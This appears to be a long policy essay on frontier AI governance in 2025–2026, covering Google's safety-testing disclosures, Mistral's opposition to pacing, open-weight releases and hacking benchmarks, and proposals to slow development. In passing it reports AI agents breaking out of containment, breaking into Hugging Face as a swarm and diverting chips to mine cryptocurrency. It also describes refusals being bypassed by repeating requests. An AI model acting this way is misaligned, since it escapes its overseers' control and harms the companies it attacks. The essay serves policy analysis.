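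Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, compiled a timeline of the following weeks. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release experimental. When Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI had tested the model, Google did not answer. The model card, published on April 16, did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to external testers without naming them.

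In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It told *TIME* it had shared the model with AISI and with the testing firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI had received it only after public release.

The parliamentarians had a stronger case about openness than about testing. The words "if at all" mean that a company could keep the Seoul promise by admitting that no government had tested its model. Google instead took five months to tell the public about AISI's role. It could cite an exception for sensitive commercial information, but the names of its testers hardly seem to qualify, since it published them later.

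Google's practice has since improved. It gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 in late 2025, and its report on Argon has sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The parliamentarians may have helped, but Google was also facing new European rules at the time. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Google pays some of its testers, which weakens their independence, and that nobody formally audits its safety evaluations.

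### What Britain gains from a lab in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in Britain, which benefits from the tax and expertise they bring. British courts and regulators also have power over what the lab does in the country. In 2017 the data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Britain has since gained the power to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but the law applies only to deals completed since November 2020, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

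None of this gave Britain control over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. No British law in 2025 required a developer to submit a model for testing before releasing it. AISI therefore depended on Google's cooperation, and it still relies largely on agreements with the company. Isaac and Larter describe a memorandum from December 2025 that gives AISI access to Google DeepMind's models, data and ideas for joint research, including work on monitoring how models reason. Such memoranda are usually not legally binding, so Google could probably withdraw without breaking the law.

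Location doesn't explain AISI's access very well either. In late 2024 AISI tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, although both companies are in San Francisco. A few months later, it didn't get a model from Google DeepMind, which is in London, until after its release. AISI's technical skill and the companies' wish to be on good terms with governments probably matter more than a lab's location.

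The United States has more direct power over the lab than Britain does. Alphabet, an American company, funds Google DeepMind and designs the chips it uses. The US government used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5, and it could do the same to a Google model. Britain could make work harder for the lab's London staff, but Google could respond by moving more of that work to California.

Britain's best source of influence may be the researchers, because they would be hard for Google to replace. It has already lost several senior people. Nolan reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, and that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI. But researchers who leave in protest may simply strengthen an American rival. Those who stay have had limited success. In 2024, around 200 of the lab's employees asked Google to end its military contracts,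 and less than a year later the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

### Does a rich parent make the lab more patient?

Google can delay a model release more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. Alphabet's revenue was almost $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with growth from search and cloud services, according to Lundy in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. That is well above what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Most of Alphabet's revenue goes on costs, but the company doesn't need to impress investors with its next model to survive. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months late in August, and Alphabet could absorb the delay.

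Race models also suggest that a company like Alphabet should be more patient. In Gan's model, labs have less reason to hurry when the prize for arriving first is a smaller share of their value. Alphabet also has an unusually large amount to lose in a catastrophe.

But the model treats a lab's other income as separate from the race, and at Google it isn't. People can ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, so falling behind in AI would threaten the business that pays for the lab. Gemini has more than 950 million monthly users. The same family of models answers questions in Google Search and writes advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Delaying a model could therefore hold up products across the company, giving their managers a reason to object.

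Shareholders are another source of pressure. Jeff Dean, who left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to start a research company, said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Altman argued similarly in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Shareholders may not always object to caution, though, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes and could protect a slower Google DeepMind from impatient shareholders, but the lab's leaders could not do so on their own.

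## Why does Mistral refuse to slow down, and do its arguments hold?

Mistral has no parent company, so its leaders could slow down without asking anyone above them. They refuse, partly because they need stronger models to keep customers and investors, and partly because they think the leading labs are using safety fears to protect their position. Some of their criticism is right, but most of it supports slowing the leading labs first, and none of it explains what Mistral would do once its own models were as capable as those labs' models.

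### What Mistral sells

Mistral builds custom AI systems for companies and governments. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its September 2026 funding announcement, reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which lets customers keep their data on their own computers. It also sells computing power from its own data centres.

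Much of Mistral's appeal lies in its independence from American suppliers. Stan (2026) reports in *Mistral CEO* that Arthur Mensch, the company's co-founder and chief executive, warns businesses that closed providers keep their data and compete with them. Stan adds that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door". The warning became more persuasive in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its two strongest models on the US government's orders. According to 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the suspension lasted 18 days and European banks, hospitals and government departments lost their best tools. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, called the restrictions an unprecedented step towards making such cut-offs normal.

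Open weights also make it easier for customers to leave. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that one unnamed Mistral customer switched to models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, ran them on European servers and halved its costs. This is only one case, but it suggests that a European company can use Chinese models to get some of the independence Mistral offers, for less money.

In an October essay called "Build or surrender", Mensch replies that a company relying on other people's open models cannot decide what comes out next or under what licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, agrees but applies the same point to Mistral. When Mistral announced Large 4 on October 6, it promised the weights by the end of the month but did not name a licence. A company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris still relies on somebody else's model, though that model comes under European law.

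### What a slowdown would cost

Mistral has promised its investors rapid growth. Its €3 billion round nearly doubled the €11.7 billion valuation it had reached a year earlier, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Samsung led the round, and the co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

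Much of this money is for compute. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). It is also a partner, with Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX, in an €8.5 billion data-centre campus near Paris. The campus should open by 2028 and reach full capacity of 1.4 gigawatts in 2030 (lettersfromprometheus, *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*). If Mistral slowed down, it could use idle training chips to serve customers, but it would have trouble explaining to investors why it needed six times as many.

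A slowdown would also weaken Mistral's case for political support. Berthelot and Bergen (2025) described Mistral as the last European start-up that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. But Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argues that Europe can gain more from using AI than from building the most advanced models. Mensch is trying to persuade politicians otherwise. He points out that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. In May he told a French parliamentary inquiry that the next 24 months would decide Europe's share of the value AI creates (The French Tech Journal, *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, 2026). It would be hard for him to announce a pause after asking EU leaders for speed, capital and coordination, as he did on November 13 (观察者网, *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局*, 2026).

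Slowing down may still hurt Mistral less than Mensch implies. Mistral AI writes that customers used to ask who could build the most powerful model, and now ask how to use AI without giving up control. If so, Mistral could keep installing and adapting its existing models during a slowdown. The bigger risk is that Chinese developers would carry on and win more of its customers, so how much a slowdown would hurt Mistral depends heavily on who else slows down.

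### The fight over Europe's rules in 2023

Mistral opposed special rules for powerful models long before anyone asked it to slow down. In November 2023, when the company was about seven months old, EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, Europe's main law on AI. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mensch argued that the law should regulate products, not the models inside them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, also campaigned against strict rules. The compromise reached that December kept binding rules for general-purpose models and added duties for the most powerful ones.

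Mistral's supporters had presented it as an open European alternative to the American companies. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft and began selling closed models through Microsoft's cloud. Critics accused it of abandoning open source, though Mensch insisted the company was still committed to it (Fortune, 2025).

Mensch's objections clearly predate the 2026 dispute. But his position already suited Mistral's business in 2023, and the Microsoft deal suggests that Mistral cared less about independence from American companies when one of them had something it needed.

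### Mistral's answer to the call for pacing

In June 2026 Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "fear marketing", saying they wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026)). Mistral repeated the accusation after Amodei called for pacing on September 12. It told Reuters in a statement that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position" and that they were pushing for regulation that favoured them. It added that the risks had been clear for months.

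Other Europeans agreed, according to *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, objected to enforcing a gap between large labs and newcomers through "arbitrary thresholds". Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that it was time to accelerate. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant to European companies because they first had to catch up.

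In a CNBC interview on September 29, Mensch called the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" and argued that companies need systems to contain AI agents. He described the American labs' lead as "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next-generation model to narrow it "very significantly". Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral had no plans to slow down.

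### Did the leading labs cause the danger?

Mensch has good evidence of negligence. He could point to the break-ins by four companies' models and to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on safety grounds the day before the interview.

The accusation that the debate was a cover is harder to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their first incidents themselves in July, weeks before Amodei's essay, which suggests they weren't trying to hide them. Google fits the accusation better, since it confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper had reported them. Mistral's point about timing is also weak, because the American warnings were not new. In February, after Altman had proposed an international agency for superintelligence, Mensch said that warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics" (*CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*). Mistral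 can't easily complain both that its rivals warned too late and that their earlier warnings were a distraction. It could answer that it takes risks from agents seriously and doubts only the more extreme scenarios.

Even if Mensch is right about the negligence, his argument gives governments a reason to restrain the leading labs. It would count against pacing only if better habits alone could make the labs' models safe. It also reveals little about Mistral, whose lack of reported break-ins may only reflect weaker models or less effort to find them.

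### Would a slowdown protect the companies in front?

The best version of this argument comes from outside the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and that its proposals all benefit it. If governments required every lab to adopt the testing that Anthropic already does, its rivals would have to make most of the changes.

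Karpf also doubts Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside the labs. Bank supervisors can do this kind of work because governments require it and can impose heavy fines, but evaluators whom a lab invites have no such power. Karpf also expects that evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the lab if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn.

These are serious objections to letting AI companies write their own rules, but they don't support Mistral's conclusion. A government could slow the leading labs without letting them choose the terms, and Karpf wants stronger government enforcement. Amodei also wants laws, and defends voluntary standards as something companies can do while legislators work on them.

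Mistral has motives too, so arguing over motives won't settle the question. Its policy paper asks for faster adoption of AI in public procurement and for data centres under European control, according to daily.dev's *European AI*. Those policies could bring Mistral contracts and compute, and it would also gain if its rivals slowed down and it did not. The answer depends on how a given rule would change the gap between leaders and followers.

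Suppose a developer is six months behind, and all developers would otherwise advance at the same speed. The table shows how far behind it would be after one year under three simple rules.

| Rule | Follower's lag after one year |
|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 6 months |
| Every developer works at half speed | 12 months |
| Only the leading labs work at half speed | 0 months |

If every lab works at half speed, a lab that is behind takes twice as long to make the same progress. Roland Lescure, France's finance minister, was describing this outcome when he accused the leaders of "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". But if only the leading labs slow down, the lab behind them catches up within the year. Mistral therefore has a reason to oppose a uniform slowdown and an equally good reason to support one that starts with the leading labs. It does not distinguish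 between the two in its public statements.

The leading labs' conduct doesn't fit the accusation very well either. OpenAI cancelled a model and Anthropic postponed a training run without asking Mistral to do anything, and both decisions gave every follower some time to catch up. A stronger worry for Mistral is the cost of compliance. A thorough test for biological or cyber risks costs roughly the same for any developer, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Governments could reduce that burden by paying for some of the testing.

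### Is it enough to monitor and contain agents?

Mensch told CNBC that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. This is the best of his arguments as practical advice. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet because of a configuration error, and proper isolation would have prevented the break-in that followed.

But containment can fail even when a developer tries to isolate a model. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment before they reached Hugging Face's systems. A barrier that holds today's models may not hold later ones that are better at finding security flaws. Slowing capability growth would give engineers more time to build better barriers, so pacing and containment work well together.

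Mistral also has limited control over its models. It gives the businesses it works with monitoring systems for their agents, which are useful if the businesses turn them on. But anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can run it without any monitoring, and a criminal probably would.

Delangue's position is more complete than Mensch's. He opposes a slowdown even though OpenAI's models broke into his company, but he supports Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators could check whether a lab's containment works, which customers and rivals cannot do from outside. Mensch instead asks people to trust that companies will contain their agents, even though he had just accused several of them of negligence.

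### Are size thresholds arbitrary?

Brooks has a point about thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, but nothing changes suddenly at that number. Better training methods also let small models do what only large ones could before, so a fixed compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. For example, Alibaba's ROME agent had only 30 billion parameters when it diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency.

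Legislators use compute thresholds despite their flaws because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while dangerous abilities may become apparent only afterwards. Any threshold is arbitrary, but developers still benefit from knowing what it is, as drivers do with a speed limit. Legislators could correct the worst errors by adding tests of what a model can do, or by updating the threshold as methods improve.

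Thresholds also usually help smaller companies, because a law without one must impose the same duties on every developer or none on the leading labs. But Brooks is worried specifically about open innovation "at or near the frontier", where a newcomer could face the full duties before it has a leading lab's income. Phasing in the duties would help such a company more than abolishing the threshold, which would also free the largest labs from special duties.

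### What Mistral says and publishes about safety

Mistral publishes little about severe risks, and by mid-2026 it had not produced the safety framework it promised in Seoul. It focuses on tools that let customers control a model's behaviour. Besides its monitoring systems, it has offered a moderation service since November 2024 that sorts text into nine categories, including violence, self-harm and personal information.

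This approach goes back to its first model, Mistral 7B, released in September 2023. The model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, while Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's models refused. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake". He compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software.

The comparison between models and programming languages was more convincing in 2023. A programming language does nothing until a skilled person writes a program in it, and Mistral 7B could do little without close supervision. Mensch now advertises that Large 4 can work "for hours and hours" on a task, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). A model like that can do much of the skilled work itself, including for criminals.

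Mensch has long doubted that AI will surpass humans in general. In 2024 he called other executives' interest in AGI "very religious" and said that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in it (Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). By January 2026, in a podcast that Global Advisors quotes, he was describing AGI as a "north star", a direction for improving systems over time. He played down apocalyptic risks again that October.

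Mensch's scepticism about superintelligence helps explain his refusal to slow down, since he would see little reason to give up revenue to prevent something he does not expect. But the break-ins of 2026 did not require superintelligence, and an attack on a hospital would not either. Even if he is right about superintelligence, he would still need a better answer to these nearer dangers.

### Catching up with the danger

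Mensch blames the danger on the leading labs while promising to match what they build. On October 8, nine days after the CNBC interview, he said on French radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants. If he is right, Mistral will soon have models that can do what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it will need the precautions he says his rivals neglected.

Independent tests suggest that catching up will take longer. Mistral launched Large 4 a week after the interview, and at the end of October the model's score on the Intelligence Index was less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's. If Large 4 was the next-generation model Mensch had in mind, it did not narrow the gap as much as he expected. Six times as much compute should help, but the leading labs are also adding capacity. Mistral's models are therefore probably less dangerous for now than Mensch's claims about catching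 up imply.

Mistral could defend itself better by admitting that it is well behind. Abbou's demand to catch up first fits the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which the follower advances at full speed while the leader waits. But the leader waits only if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. Mensch has given the leading labs no reason to expect this, because he has not named a level of capability at which Mistral would slow down or a safeguard it would need before going further.

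Mistral could promise to follow a common pace of development once its models reached a stated level. The promise would hardly restrict the company for now if it is as far behind as the tests suggest, but it soon would if Mensch is right that the gap will close within months. That may be one reason he has not made the promise.

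## What changes when developers behind the frontier publish their model weights?

Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon publish model weights that anyone can download and keep. Even if Mistral changed its mind about slowing down, it could not take back the models it has already released. Publishing wins a trailing developer users it might not get otherwise. It also ends the developer's control over the model, so abilities that a leading lab has guarded for a few months become available to everyone, including criminals.

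### Why followers publish and leaders mostly don't

A developer behind the frontier has trouble charging much for its model, so it gives up less by publishing the weights. Publishing also lets it reach customers who want to keep their data in-house. As AISI explains, these customers can also adapt the model to their work, and the developer can't later change or discontinue the version they rely on.

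Publishing can also build a reputation quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American start-up, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it immediately took first place on a leaderboard where people compare coding results without knowing which model produced them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026) states that K3 was the first open model to beat every closed one there.

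Moonshot also had a more practical reason to publish the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own chips. Moonshot can still earn money from some of them. TechInformed reports that K3's licence allows free internal use but requires certain firms that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

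Open models put pressure on the leaders' prices too. In AISI's July tests, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leaders' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

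Leading labs have more to lose from publishing their weights than developers behind the frontier do. If Anthropic published its best model, other companies could sell access to it without paying to train it. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models but keep their best ones closed. They also have a safety reason for doing so, but outsiders can't tell how much it influences the decision because it coincides with their commercial interest. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", but OpenAI would be among the biggest losers in such a world.

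### What a developer can no longer do

When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, customers lost access to it. A similar order to Moonshot today would not end access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because copies of the weights are on computers Moonshot does not control.

Closed developers can also add restrictions after releasing a model. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that Anthropic decided in December to block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Moonshot could add a similar block to its own app, but it would not affect people running their own copies of Kimi.

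Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for suspicious requests, filter them and ban the people who send them, because every request passes through their systems. A developer that publishes its weights has to rely mainly on what it taught the model during training, such as refusing harmful requests. Users with the weights can often train these refusals away, though sometimes they don't have to. In AISI's hacking tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

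Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so running the model takes a group of data-centre chips. Most hobbyists therefore can't run it, but a criminal group with money can rent the chips.

### How the lag becomes a deadline

Restricted AI capabilities can spread quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5. About five months later, on November 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos at hacking, became free to download.

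AISI gave Kimi and Mythos 5 ten attempts each at breaking into a simulated company network. Kimi completed the whole attack three times and Mythos 5 twice. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These results show that the two models are roughly level, but there were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

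The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have open models of similar ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has completed AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 did. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if the usual cyber lag of four to seven months holds, an open model should complete the network between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

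Some of that time is less useful than it looks, because fixes take a while to reach users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether a model could exploit this delay in Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software companies therefore need to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

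The cost of using an ability also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At the 13-fold rate, an ability costs about a third as much after five months, and a $42 attack would cost about $3 after a year.

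This is only an illustration, since Roodman and Bye studied mathematics, science and games of skill, and hacking may not follow the same trend. If it does, defenders will save money too. But an attacker needs only one successful attempt, so cheap repeated attempts may help attackers more than defenders.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

To limit this problem, Moonshot took the unusual step of removing security material and security tasks from the training of the version it planned to publish, while keeping the general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws late in training. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

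It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. To pass, the model had to write an attack that could run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
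| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The rest probably came from better general coding ability, because many of the skills needed to attack complicated software are also needed to repair it. Removing more data would probably have made Kimi worse at programming, and Moonshot's customers would have noticed.

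Removing the data kept Kimi below DeepSeek's model on this test, so by Moonshot's measure the release did not raise the level of hacking skill available to everyone, though the unfiltered version would have raised it. The results of AISI's tests, which cover whole attacks on a network, are less reassuring, because Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on them.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. It argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro met this standard because the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The standard has the same weakness as Meta's 2025 promise, since it allows a follower to publish weights with almost any dangerous capability once a leading lab has released a model that has it.

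Still, Moonshot deserves some credit. Removing knowledge suits an open model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can't recover a missing skill by rewording a request. They would have to train it back in, which takes data, chips and expertise. Moonshot also published its comparison of the model with and without the removal, which Maier calls rare, though nobody outside the company can check the internal test. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the company had made some progress in three months.

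Amazon gives outsiders more information for judging its release of Ergo than Mistral gives for Mistral Large 4. Amazon has published a safety framework with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so readers can compare any test results for Ergo with limits set in advance. Mistral had no such framework by mid-2026, so it is hard to know what result would have stopped it from publishing Large 4. Both models are further behind the frontier than Kimi, so a mistake in releasing either would probably matter less.

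### Are open weights worth the risk?

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, that urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in keeping open models unrestricted. Nvidia, for example, sells chips for running models, and open weights increase the number of potential buyers.

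They can be right despite their commercial interest. Outside researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and AISI's model transparency team uses them. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

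Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. This is a good objection for hospitals and small firms, which often run old software and employ few security experts. It is weaker for large technology companies, which can repair their systems quickly, and whose repairs also protect many smaller customers.

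Supporters also argue that open weights prevent a few companies, or one government, from controlling everyone's access to AI. An open model would have kept working while Anthropic's strongest models were suspended in June. However, only organisations with a lot of computing power could run a large open model without an outside provider.

People disagree about how much harm open weights have caused so far. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious damage. He contrasted this with predictions of "an actual disaster" if such a model reached criminals.

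A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. The wave is poor evidence against open weights. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), the researchers who found the worst flaws, in the web language PHP, had used closed models from OpenAI and Google.

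Lambert's argument holds up reasonably well for models at the level of spring 2026. It can't settle the question for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been public for only a month by early December, or for stronger future models. Successful attackers also rarely reveal which tools they used, so public evidence of harm from open models would be slow to appear.

American oversight focuses less on the models that are hardest to control. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not appear to cover open ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous after release, but it can't recall published weights, so an open model needs a review before release.

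### How much followers borrow from leaders

Developers behind the frontier keep up partly through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. Anthropic has complained that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts ran 16 million exchanges with Claude. Forkast discusses the complaint in an article on Moonshot, which did not respond to Forkast's questions.

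Distillation can pass on only what appears in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this limit may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking in July. On 41 flaws in Chrome's code, the best American models gained full control of the browser about 20 times on average, and K3 never did. Claude's filters block many hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of hacking.

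Only a few months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking, after Moonshot did much more of its own reinforcement learning. If distillation did hold K3 back, Moonshot was able to train the missing skills without it. So better protection against copying would slow followers down but probably wouldn't stop them.

Followers also learn from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Even a secret method can help followers once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length first, but kept most of the details private. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published its training method.

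The followers also have ideas of their own. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, says a shortage of computing power forced the company to concentrate on basic research and efficiency. American companies have in turn borrowed from the followers. According to Fortune, the start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Still, a developer that depends on copying will find it easier to stay close behind a leader than to overtake it.

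### China's draft export controls

Because most of the strongest open models come from China, Chinese rules could affect what the rest of the world can download. On October 16, 2026, a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to create or alter malicious software and would restrict tools that find security flaws automatically, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. Moonshot must have started its data removal before the draft appeared, so the draft probably did not prompt it, though the company may have known the controls were coming.

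AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's draft AI export rules exempt technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The draft also does not cover access to Chinese models through websites and apps.

Exempting published weights makes sense because no export rule can retrieve them. Licensing new releases matters more. Even a simplified licence could give Chinese officials a chance to examine a restricted model and block it before publication. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, so officials seem more likely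 to block specialised hacking tools than a general model like Kimi that is also good at hacking.

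## Which companies must join a slowdown for it to work?

If the leading labs slow down and other developers don't, the others will eventually catch up and create the same danger. How long that takes depends on how far behind they are and how fast they can go. For a pause of several weeks, the three leading labs would need to involve only Meta and xAI, which are close enough to take advantage of it. A slowdown of a year would probably also need Moonshot, Amazon and a few more, or some way of holding them back. The one agreement that American companies signed in 2026 does not limit speed.

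### From a one-sentence request to a waiting period

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two days later, Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the signatories wanted to be able to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

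Many of the letter's signatories also had a mild slowdown in mind. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who described a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball wanted to limit an expected acceleration, which is very different from a pause.

The signatories turned to a government because they thought no company or country could slow AI down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

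Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two depend on other companies and on governments.

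Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

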